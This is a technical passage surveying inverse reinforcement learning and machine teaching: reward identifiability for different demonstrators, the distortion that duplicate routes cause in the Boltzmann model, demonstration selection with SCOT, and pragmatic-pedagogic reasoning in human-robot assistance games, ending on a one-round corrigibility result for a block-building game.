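Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected, even with unlimited data, for three kinds of demonstrator. The first is an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action, the second is a Boltzmann demonstrator who follows the action rule, and the third follows a maximum causal entropy policy, which extends the maximum-entropy idea to tasks with random outcomes. This last policy has the same form as the action rule but replaces Q with a "soft" version that includes a bonus for future choice. A state with k equally good actions is worth an extra (ln k)/λ. At A in the three-path example, this bonus doubles the weight of the turning that leads to two paths, so each path again has probability 1/3.

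A learner can't detect potential shaping from any of the three demonstrators. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. For example, the walker could receive an extra 3 for entering N and lose 3 for leaving it. Without discounting, every complete walk would have the same total reward as before, so her choices wouldn't change.

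| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that her policy can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal, uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the optimal set in every state the same |
| Boltzmann, λ known | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Maximum causal entropy, λ known | The same as for Boltzmann |

For an optimal demonstrator, the exact condition is that a new reward R′ is undetectable if there is a function Ψ such that, in every state s, the average of R′ + γΨ(s′) over next states s′ equals Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is lower for all others. Ψ is the value of each state under the new reward. Making the bog ten times worse satisfies this condition, but it would change how often a Boltzmann walker steps into it.

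The two noisy demonstrators behave differently in the three-path example, but they leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward. A learner can recover the reward equally well from either one, but only if it knows which rule the demonstrator follows.

Noisy demonstrators have a further advantage when the learner sees only trajectories and not the policy. They take every action with some probability, so they eventually visit every state they can reach. Optimal demonstrators may never visit some states, and the reward there could be almost anything. An unvisited state could even hold a large reward, if the penalty for entering it is large enough to keep an optimal demonstrator away.

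The robot doesn't need this extra detail about the reward on the old grid, but the detail becomes useful after the building work. If E costs an extra 1, the robot should take the east route, at a total cost of 3. If E costs an extra 3, it should take the north route, at a cost of 4. A noisy demonstrator on the old grid can help the robot choose between these routes, but a perfect one can't. Skalse and colleagues caution that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann, and that their results depend on the learner having the right model.

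Their result for the optimal demonstrator also assumes that she uses every optimal action. Any action she never takes must then be worse, so if she always goes north, r(N) > r(E) and not just r(N) ≥ r(E).

Skalse and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. This excludes some strange ways of breaking ties. For example, if going north with any probability is optimal, a walker could in principle encode her entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability she chooses. A learner that knew the code could recover the whole function, while one that expected an even split would see only a slightly uneven one. A human who presses a button to tell the robot what she wants is using a simpler version of the same method.

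### Duplicate routes

If somebody divides the east square into two identical lanes, the walker has three equally good routes. The path rule gives each a probability of 1/3, so its predicted probability that she goes east rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Nothing she cares about has changed, and she may still go each way half the time. If she does, a learner that uses the path rule and has separate features for N and E will infer that the north route is worth ln 2 more to her (again with λ = 1), only because the map was divided differently.

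Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this problem is unavoidable when robots learn from movements. A robot arm can follow a continuous range of paths, and some regions contain many more similar paths than others. The Boltzmann model comes from theories of choice between distinct options, and economists had long known that duplicate options distort its predictions. One fix from economics is to assume that people first choose an attribute, such as "east", and then choose an option that has it.

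Bobu and colleagues extend this idea to continuous paths. Their model, LESS, divides each path's usual Boltzmann weight by the density of similar paths around it:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(reward of ζ) / (total similarity of ζ to all available paths)

With two identical east lanes, each lane has a density of 2 and the north route has a density of 1. The weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the walker again goes north half the time. This result depends on how similarity is defined. If the definition is so broad that north and east count as alike, all three routes have the same density, and the duplicate lane gets as much weight as any other route. The same is true if the lanes differ slightly and the definition is too narrow to group them. Bobu and colleagues set the breadth automatically from the spread of the available paths.

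They tested the prediction with 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Each participant chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good path on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the original one, and 41% chose the left. The Boltzmann model had predicted 23% for this group, while LESS had predicted no change from 47.5%.

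The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group contained only 37 people, and a rough 95% interval for the true share runs from 25% to 57%, so duplicates may still have had a moderate effect. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. The experiment is good evidence that people don't count near-copies in full, but weaker evidence that they ignore them completely.

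In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations from each model and had a learner interpret them using each model. The learner did better when its model matched the demonstrator's, so LESS is an improvement only for demonstrators who group similar paths together, as people seemed to do in the experiment. LESS kept its advantage when the learner didn't know about two features that affected which paths the demonstrator considered similar. Bobu and colleagues are cautious about this result, because a hidden feature that made every path look different to the demonstrator would bring her behaviour close to the Boltzmann model.

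Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task while keeping it away from a laptop. A robot can't list every path an arm could take, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. They repeated the inference with different samples to see how much the conclusions varied. In the laptop task, with one demonstration, LESS gave more consistent conclusions for samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with samples of 300 or more. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to its tendency to give most weight to demonstrations in sparse regions, which can make it consistently wrong if those demonstrations are misleading. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the test couldn't show which model was more accurate.

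Under either model, the robot learns nothing about the human's goal from which of the two buttons she presses. Both buttons give her the same immediate reward, so each model makes each button 50% likely under either goal. Adding a second left button would raise the Boltzmann model's probability of "left" to 2/3, but under both goals, so her choice would still tell the robot nothing. Any tie-breaking rule that depends only on how much each button is worth to her has the same limitation.

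## Teachers that choose demonstrations for a learner whose tie-breaking is unknown

A learner has to guess how a demonstrator breaks ties, but a demonstrator who is deliberately teaching can choose demonstrations for which the guess matters less. In machine teaching, the teacher knows what to teach and looks for the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner will learn it. For IRL, Brown and Niekum define the problem as finding the fewest demonstrations that bring the learner's policy within ε of the teacher's, measured by the teacher's reward.

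### Gravel and grass

A delivery robot can cross a yard on one metre of gravel (action 1) or one metre of grass (action 2). The reward per metre is w₁ for gravel and w₂ for grass, and the robot knows that both are negative. The teacher's true weights are w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −2, so she crosses on the gravel. The robot can conclude only that w₁ ≥ w₂. If it settles on w₁ = w₂ = −1, its reward fits the demonstration, but the two actions tie, so it may choose the grass and lose 1 under the true weights.

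Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, close this gap with a margin. Their learner accepts only rewards that make the shown action at least ε better than any other, so it can't infer equal weights and always takes the gravel. But if the teacher is indifferent (both weights are −1) and happens to take the gravel, this learner wrongly concludes that grass is worse. Like mistaking the walker's habit for a dislike, this error does no harm until the layout changes. In the next yard, the gravel path is 3 metres long and the grass path is 2. With a margin of 1, the robot may infer that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −2. It then values the gravel path at −3 and the grass path at −4, so it takes the gravel, although the grass path's true value is −2. With a margin of 0.4 and w₂ = −1.4, it would value the grass path at −2.8 and correctly take it. If the robot has w₁ right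 and puts w₂ exactly ε too low, it never loses more than ε for each metre of grass it avoids.

An indifferent teacher could also show both crossings, which establishes that w₁ = w₂, just as the walker's two routes did. But a learner that requires a margin would then need each action to be better than the other by ε, which no reward can satisfy.

A teacher who can choose the yard can avoid ties, so she doesn't need to know how the learner breaks them. To show that gravel is strictly better, she can take 1.5 metres of gravel when 1 metre of grass is available. This gives 1.5w₁ ≥ w₂, and because w₁ is negative, w₂ must be lower than w₁. To show that the two surfaces are about equal, she needs two yards. She takes the gravel in a yard where the grass is 10% longer, and the grass in a yard where the gravel is 10% longer. Both choices are strictly best for an indifferent teacher, so a learner with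 a small margin can accept them. With or without a margin, the learner concludes that w₁ and w₂ differ by at most 10%, and it will choose the longer route only when that route is less than 10% longer.

### The rewards that fit a demonstration

Brown and Niekum call the set of rewards that make a policy optimal its behavioural equivalence class. To derive its half-spaces, they write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of its features. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals that the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of the action is then w·μ(s, a), where w is the vector of weights. If a is optimal, its value is at least as high as that of any other action b:

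w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each inequality of this kind defines one half-space. In the yard, μ is (1, 0) for gravel and (0, 1) for grass, so the inequality reduces to w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. A demonstration's equivalence class uses only the inequalities for the actions shown, so it is at least as large as the policy's class. A teacher wants to make the two equal.

In Brown and Niekum's grid of six squares, the optimal policy goes round the grey square even from the top-right corner. The detour from that corner visits white squares at steps 1, 3 and 4 that the direct route avoids, while the direct route visits the grey square at step 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy is optimal only if the penalty for grey is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times the penalty for white. As in the gravel example, the teacher takes a longer path, which rules out equal penalties.

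Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing if its weights lie in the policy's equivalence class and its reward is not the same in every state. This is true inside the class but can fail on its boundary. In the first yard, equal weights are on the boundary and make gravel and grass both optimal, so a robot that splits ties evenly loses 0.5 on average. (A third feature with a different weight would keep the reward from being constant.) A learner that draws its weights at random from a continuous range will almost never land on the boundary, but one that prefers equal weights unless they are inconsistent with the data could easily do so.

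### Covering the half-spaces

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), chooses demonstrations that together establish every half-space the policy needs:

1. Compute the optimal policy from the true reward, and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down the half-spaces that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Use linear programming to remove each half-space that the others already imply.
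4. Simulate the policy several times from each starting state, and record which half-spaces each run establishes.
5. Add the run that establishes the most half-spaces still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

Step 5 is a greedy solution to set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The usual guarantee for this method is logarithmic. Brown and Niekum instead give 1 − 1/e, which is the guarantee for covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) derive a logarithmic guarantee for a related learner. They show that finding the smallest set of demonstrations is NP-hard, and that the greedy method needs at most about log(|A| − 1) times as many demonstrations as the smallest set, where |A| is the number of actions.

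SCOT replaced a method from Cakmak and Lopes's *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012) that measures the learner's uncertainty as a volume. The method draws random weight vectors from a cube and calculates the share that satisfy all the inequalities so far. It adds the demonstration that reduces this share the most and stops when the share falls below a threshold.

This measure fails when actions are tied. If the teacher shows both of two tied actions, the remaining weights must satisfy an equation, and the set of solutions has no volume. With eight features, a seven-dimensional set of rewards may remain, but the method reports zero uncertainty and stops. The greedy rule favors this outcome, because returning to a state already shown and taking the other tied action reduces the volume the most. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the method finishes without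 demonstrating anything from the top-right corner, so the learner doesn't find out what to do there.

The comparison used 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. The learner inferred the most likely reward and planned with it.

| Method | State-action pairs shown | Average reward lost | States with a wrong action | Time (seconds) |
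|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random choice of optimal actions | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |

The volume method stopped adding demonstrations too early, even after nearly three hours of sampling. Learners taught with random demonstrations also lost very little reward, so most of SCOT's advantage over the volume method in reward came from showing more pairs. SCOT's selection made a bigger difference to the share of wrong actions, although many of the wrong actions after random teaching must have lost little reward. Without step 3, SCOT would have shown 67 pairs. Ties were only one of the volume method's weaknesses, because in a separate test where the teacher never varied her choice, it still showed too few demonstrations when there were ten or more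 features.

### When the teacher has several optimal actions

Brown and Niekum assume that the teacher's policy takes all optimal actions equally often. Their list of half-spaces therefore includes both directions of every tie, and SCOT has to show both actions unless another state provides the same information. They prove that the algorithm always finishes by assuming that every optimal action is available as a demonstration. But step 4 only samples the policy, and five runs from a state with two tied actions will miss one of them about 6% of the time. If no other run supplies the missing half-space, the loop in step 5 never ends as written. Listing the tied actions instead of sampling them would fix this. Brown and Niekum don't say what a learner should do when its inferred weights produce a tie that the teacher doesn't have.

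Lopes and Melo's teacher leaves tied states out. In one of their examples, a learner can take a safe action that leads to a reward of 1 per step, or a risky one that leads to 2 per step but succeeds with probability p at each attempt. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, correct the earlier formula and give p = (1 − γ)/γ as the point where the actions tie, which is 1/9 when γ = 0.9. At that value, the shortest successful demonstration omits this choice. The learner looks for the highest state values that satisfy the constraints, and without a constraint both actions lead to states with the same maximum value, so it treats the omitted choice as a tie. If p were 1/2, omitting the choice would wrongly teach the learner that the actions tie.

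Bharti and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a single correct action in every state. Their learner copies behaviour without inferring a reward, and it treats each shown action as strictly better than the alternatives. If its final weights leave a tie, it may break the tie in any way, so the teacher must choose demonstrations that leave no ties.

A teacher can still include ties in a task by adding a rule for breaking them. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, a player must pick the diamond with the most edges from six slots, and the rightmost one if several are equal. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule to a learner that scores each slot by its position and its number of edges. On the first board, the teacher picks a diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 with one edge fewer, so an edge must add more to the score than five slot positions. On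 the second, the best diamonds have equal edges and the teacher picks the one on the right, so a position further right must add to the score. The learner then breaks ties correctly, but by treating position as a small part of a diamond's value.

### Agreeing on an order in advance

A teacher needs fewer demonstrations if she knows which hypothesis the learner will choose when several fit. Gao, Ries and colleagues study this case in *Preference-based Teaching* (2017), where the learner ranks all hypotheses before the lesson and then adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples.

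Suppose the penalty for crossing a metre of grass is c times the penalty for a metre of gravel, where c is a whole number from 1 to 10. The true value is 4. The teacher shows that c is at least 4 by taking 3.5 metres of gravel instead of 1 metre of grass. She shows that c is at most 4 by taking 1 metre of grass instead of 4.5 metres of gravel. Without a shared order for choosing among the values that fit, she needs both demonstrations. If she and the learner both know that the learner prefers the lowest value that fits, the first is enough, even if c has no upper limit.

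The saving depends on the teacher being right about the order. A learner that prefers the highest value would conclude from the first demonstration that c is 10. Given a choice between 9 metres of gravel and 1 metre of grass, it would take the gravel at a cost of 9, although the grass costs only 4. The second demonstration would have prevented this mistake under either order, so here one extra demonstration removes the need for the teacher and learner to agree on an order.

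The order in which a learner favors hypotheses can also make teaching impossible. If the paths in every yard are equally long, a learner that favors ties over strict preferences can't be taught that gravel is better, because every demonstration also fits "equally good". A learner that favors strict preferences can learn either strict preference from one demonstration and a tie from two.

An order could become a private code. If the teacher and learner choose the order after they know the reward, they can put the correct hypothesis first and need no demonstrations. They could also number ten identical yards and agree that a crossing in the fourth yard means c = 4, whatever the teacher shows there. Theorists usually exclude such codes by requiring a learner that has reached a conclusion to keep it after seeing more examples that fit it. A fixed order always meets this condition, because further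 examples only eliminate competing hypotheses. The numbered yards violate it, because a second crossing in the seventh yard would change the answer. However, the teacher and learner must still share the fixed order before the lesson.

Brown and Niekum propose a softer version, in which the learner assumes that the teacher has chosen informative demonstrations. Like Bayesian IRL, it first scores each reward by how well it explains the actions. It then lowers the reward's probability if the demonstrations it received are much more or less informative than those SCOT would have chosen for that reward. In one example, a single demonstration in a row of orange, white and black states fits several policies, which standard Bayesian IRL considers equally likely. The new learner favours the policy for which orange and black are equally good and white is worse, because a teacher with another preference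 would have shown something more informative. It can therefore infer a tie without seeing both actions. It also learned faster than Bayesian IRL in a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, but SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about the teacher was correct.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The yards worked for both kinds of learner because both understood the same features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) considers learners that don't. In its example, five squares in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether it is on the middle square, and it copies how often the teacher is there. The best policy moves to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two squares, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. The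 mirror-image policy at the left-hand end looks the same to this learner but earns −0.75.

Haug and colleagues point out that the teacher can't control which of the two the learner adopts. They suggest demonstrating a worse policy that alternates between the middle square and the one to its right. This earns 0.25, and its mirror image earns −0.25, so the worst outcome is less bad. The argument for this demonstration depends on caring about the worst outcome. If the learner picks the correct side half the time, both demonstrations earn 0 on average, and if it does so more often, the optimal demonstration is better.

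Haug and colleagues measure the problem by its teaching risk, the largest part of the true reward that can lie in directions the learner can't see. The risk runs from 0 to 1, and in this example it is 1 because the middle square contributes nothing to the reward. If the teacher gives the learner a sensor for the right-hand square, the risk falls to about 0.77 and the learner can tell the best policy from its mirror image. Their algorithm chooses the new features that reduce the risk most.

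Learners may also differ in what they can or will do. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, describe a grid where the best policy is to collect stars, but the learner avoids certain squares near them. After watching the best policy, the learner adopts the closest acceptable imitation. That imitation earns less than another policy the learner would have accepted, so a teacher who knows the constraint should demonstrate that other policy. A teacher who doesn't know it and gets no feedback generally can't do better than to demonstrate the best policy. Lopes and Melo prove that one demonstration can teach a whole class exactly only if the same policy is optimal for every learner. Otherwise, their teacher shows the class what its members have in common and teaches the remaining material individually.

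Feedback can replace some of this knowledge. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes let the teacher pick a starting state in each round and watch the learner act from there once. The teacher infers the learner's current policy and then chooses the next demonstration. She doesn't need to know how the learner updates its reward or turns it into behaviour, but she has to interpret its choices, which she does with a maximum causal entropy model. Zayanov and colleagues warn that with short runs she may give too much weight to the latest actions. A learner that takes the gravel by coin toss could then seem to prefer it. The method worked well in a simulated driving task.

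### People as learners

People may not draw the conclusions that these models predict. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) has a robot teach people its reward function. In one example, crossing mud carries the same penalty as taking three steps. If the robot makes a two-step detour to avoid the mud, a person can infer that crossing it is at least as bad as taking two steps. The person might then expect the robot to make a four-step detour as well. When it drives straight through the mud instead, the person learns that crossing is at most as bad as taking four steps.

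SCOT would evaluate the second demonstration by comparing it with paths that change one action at a time and then follow the robot's own policy. Lee and colleagues argue that people instead compare it with the whole path they expected. Their method samples rewards the person might believe in, computes the path each would lead to, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most beliefs.

Lee and colleagues tested this online with 216 participants, and excluded 4 as outliers. Participants knew which features mattered in three simple games but had to infer the weights from five or seven demonstrations. They then predicted the robot's path in six new situations per game. Half saw demonstrations chosen by the new method, and half saw ones chosen by an earlier method based on one-action changes. The researchers also varied whether the robot introduced the features gradually, which had no significant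 effect on its own.

The new method raised the share of correct answers on difficult tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. It made no significant difference overall, and participants reported more mental effort with it. The improvement on difficult tests was only just significant (p = 0.048), so it needs replication. Both sets of demonstrations left equally large sets of possible rewards, so a learner that only applied the inequalities would have been equally uncertain after either. The choice and order of demonstrations apparently affect people in ways that the inequalities don't capture. Lee and colleagues marked any optimal path correct, so the scores don't show how people break ties.

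## Teacher and learner who reason about each other

SCOT and similar methods adapt the teacher's demonstrations to a learner, but the learner usually doesn't consider why the teacher chose them. A learner that knows it is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher didn't show. Brown and Niekum's softer learner did this when it inferred a tie from a single demonstration. The teacher can anticipate such conclusions, the learner can anticipate that she will, and so on. If both reason this way from the same starting point, they may reach the same policy pair without agreeing on it beforehand.

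### Cooking without instructions

Jaime Fisac and colleagues applied this idea to assistance games in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The optimal policy pair that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute requires too much rationality and prior coordination from a person, so Fisac and colleagues borrowed a model of human teaching from cognitive science. In that model, a somewhat noisy teacher prefers examples that raise the learner's belief in the right answer, and the learner interprets the examples assuming the teacher chose them this way.

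In an assistance game, the human instead tries to maximise the pair's reward. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the human takes action a_H and the robot takes a_R in state s, when the robot's belief is b and the human's goal is θ. The human follows the Boltzmann model, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) × b(θ)

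Here β is the human's rationality parameter. The two equations are circular, because Q includes the reward that the robot will earn with its new belief b′, and b′ depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent with each other. They compute it by working backwards from the end of the task.

The test used a simulated kitchen. In one example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. She needs the robot's help because only it can purée tomatoes or toast bread. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions, reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and helps her make soup.

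Fisac and colleagues also ran games with four equally likely recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right one.

| Human's rationality | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Mutual reasoning helped little when the human's actions were very noisy, because the robot could infer little about her goal from them under any interpretation. The two columns differ in both the human's and the robot's behaviour, so they don't show how much each contributed.

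Planning for such pairs was slow because the coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described has to consider every possible decision rule for the human. With four human actions and four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives a method that avoids this search. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. Because the human knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action for each θ directly and search only over the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also works for noisy humans, provided that their choices depend on their Q-values.

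With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

The faster planner also showed how people might signal in larger games. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). A human who ignores the robot's inferences may start with bread or meat for either dish, which leaves the robot unsure. In the optimal pair, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. In games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the literal approach failed up to half the time. Malik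 and colleagues also ran a small pilot with people, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that people teach this way.

However, a faster planner doesn't solve the coordination problem. Fisac and colleagues recognised that their fixed point may not be unique. In their example, a human presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the reverse code also works if both parties expect it. They suggested that people settle such cases by converging on "focal points", the solutions that stand out, and left building this into robots to future research.

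### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, start from one particular behavior and add a fixed number of reasoning steps. Their example is a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes. The human doesn't mind where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the robot learns nothing from her first block and puts the second block on top of it. The human and then the robot each add one more block, either beside this tower ("side") or on top of it ("up").

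Goal A needs two more side blocks. Goal B needs one side block and one up block, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1, which gives these rewards for the pair:

| Human's block | Goal A, robot plays side | Goal A, robot plays up | Goal B, robot plays side | Goal B, robot plays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Up | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define four levels of reasoning, each of which takes the previous one as its model of the other party:

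1. The human acting alone builds as if the robot didn't exist. If she wants A, only side is optimal. If she wants B, side and up tie, and she chooses each half the time.
2. The literal robot assumes that the human acts alone, and updates its belief accordingly. It usually takes the action that looks best, but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot would respond to each of her actions, and chooses with that in mind.
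4. The pragmatic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic, updates its belief, and takes the best action.

The first two levels are standard IRL. The whole calculation can run inside the robot before it places its block.

### A ceiling on the literal robot's belief

Suppose that the human takes an action that is optimal for two goals. The first goal has k optimal actions and a prior probability of b, and the second has m optimal actions and a prior probability of b′. A perfectly rational human acting alone chooses evenly among her optimal actions, so she takes this one with probability 1/k under the first goal and 1/m under the second. By Bayes' rule, the literal robot's belief in the first goal becomes

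(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′).

This is below 1 whenever b′ is above 0. A more rational human wouldn't raise it, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality. If both goals have exactly the same optimal actions, k equals m and the belief doesn't change.

In the block game, side is the only optimal action for A (k = 1) and one of two for B (m = 2). If A and B are the only goals, b′ is 1 − b, and the robot's belief in A after a side block is

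2b / (1 + b).

With a prior of 20%, for example, the robot's belief in A rises to only 33%. If the robot assigns probability p to A, it expects to earn 2p by playing side and 2(1 − p) by playing up, so it plays side only if p is above one half. Since a prior of b gives p = 2b/(1 + b), this requires b > 1/3.

When the prior on A is below 1/3, a human who wants A can't get it. If she plays side, the robot still thinks B is more likely and plays up, which completes B. If she plays up, the robot is certain that she wants B and plays side, which also completes B. Either way the pair earns 0 instead of 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible here, because nothing the human does in the time available will correct its mistake.

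The threshold depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac count all side positions as one action, partly to avoid the distortion from duplicate options that Bobu and colleagues described. If the four sides of the tower counted as four separate actions, k would be 4 and m would be 5, and the prior on A would have to exceed 4/9.

### How the pragmatic robot becomes certain

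The pedagogic human considers what the literal robot will do next. Let x be the probability that it responds to side with side, and y the probability that it responds to up with up. The reward table then gives the following expected rewards:

| | Human plays side | Human plays up |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 2x | −2y |
| She wants B | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, 2x is positive and −2y is negative, so a human who wants A always prefers side. A human who wants B prefers up if x is greater than y. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate x and y by applying the Boltzmann model to the literal robot, which has its own rationality parameter β_R.

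With a prior of 20% on A and β_R = 1, the literal robot's belief in A after a side block is 33%. It expects to earn 0.67 more by playing up than by playing side, so it plays side with probability x = 1/(1 + e^0.67) ≈ 0.34. After an up block, it is certain that the human wants B and expects to earn 2 more by playing side, so it plays up with probability y = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. A human who wants B therefore expects 1.32 from side and 1.76 from up. Her two actions no longer tie because the robot makes fewer mistakes when it is more certain of her goal.

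The same is true for any prior on A strictly between 0 and 1. A perfectly rational pedagogic human plays side only if she wants A and up only if she wants B, so the pragmatic robot can identify her goal with certainty from one block. After a side block, it plays side and completes A, even if its prior on A was only 1%.

This interpretation can give the wrong result if the human isn't teaching. A human who wants B but chooses by tossing a coin will play side half the time and get A in those cases.

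### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this result extends to other games that meet two conditions. The signals must be disjoint, meaning that no action is best for the pedagogic human under more than one goal. After any of her signals, the pair must also still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such games action-separable.

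If the signals are disjoint, the pragmatic robot learns the human's goal from her first action. If teaching also doesn't reduce the reward, the pair earns as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. No policy pair can earn more than that under any goal, so this one is optimal. Because the two share one reward, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, and further levels of reasoning are unnecessary.

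The method borrows a shortcut from single-agent planning and assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is true in action-separable games. An algorithm can therefore check both conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times human actions times robot actions. This excludes the time needed to compute how much the pair can earn when the robot knows the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block game for various priors and rationality parameters, but they don't test it with people.

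Many games fail one of the conditions. The office game fails the second, because asking for 50 of each item can reduce the human's own reward. Disjoint signals are impossible when there are more goals than human actions, so a human who can only play side or up can't identify one of three goals in a single step.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that one action may remain best for several goals, a case they call split leverage. The robot then rules out some goals but not all. They leave the analysis of such games and a multi-step version of the algorithm to future research.

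### How noisy the imagined robot has to be

In the block game, the tie between side and up under goal B breaks because the pedagogic human expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes. If the literal robot instead always takes the action that looks best, and the prior on A is below 1/3, it responds to side with up and to up with side, so x and y are both 0. Whatever she does, the human earns 2 if she wants B and 0 if she wants A. She is indifferent between her actions under either goal, so the pragmatic robot can't learn her goal from what she does.

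If the prior on A is above 1/3, mistakes aren't necessary. The literal robot then responds to side with side, so a human who wants B earns 0 from side and 2 from up. The method therefore needs a noisy literal robot in exactly the cases where a literal robot without noise doesn't help.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how much noise is enough. Let κ be the amount by which the literal robot prefers up to side after the human plays side. If its belief in A is p = 2b/(1 + b), then

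κ = 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b).

When β_R is large, x is approximately e^(−β_R κ), and y is much smaller. The pedagogic human's preference for the right signal is then about 2e^(−β_R κ) under either goal. The Boltzmann model multiplies this preference by her own rationality parameter, β_H. For the signals to become unambiguous as β_R grows, it is sufficient that

β_H × e^(−β_R κ) → ∞.

Her rationality must therefore grow exponentially with the rationality of the robot she imagines. With a prior of 20% on A and β_R = 1, she needs a β_H of about 10 to play up 99% of the time when she wants B. At β_R = 10, she needs about 1,800, because up is then worth only 0.0025 more to her than side. A real person would probably not notice such a small difference.

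A very noisy robot is also a problem, because it responds almost identically to both actions. As β_R approaches 0, the preference for up under B shrinks in proportion to β_R, so β_H × β_R must go to infinity instead.

Whether the human can correct the pragmatic robot also depends on the robot's prior. At β_R = 1 and a 20% prior on A, the robot will complete A after a side block if β_H is above about 2.7. If the prior is 1%, β_H has to be above about 270. The claim that the human can correct the robot from any starting belief is therefore true for a perfectly rational human, but a moderately noisy human may still fail to correct it.

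The block game can be solved in a simpler way that doesn't involve mistakes. To earn 2 under A, both parties must play side, so the robot has to respond to side with side. A human who wants B then can't play side, because the robot would respond with side and the pair would earn 0. She has to play up, and the robot has to respond with side. No other policy pair earns 2 under both goals.

The best code in this game is therefore unique. Under B, two actions are equally good for a human acting alone, but only one of them belongs to the optimal policy pair. The robot plays side in both cases. A robot that always played side, without inferring anything, would earn just as much with a human who knew its policy. The block game shows that a few steps of reasoning can lead both parties to the only optimal pair, but it doesn't test whether they can choose among several optimal pairs.

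### Why the buttons stay ambiguous

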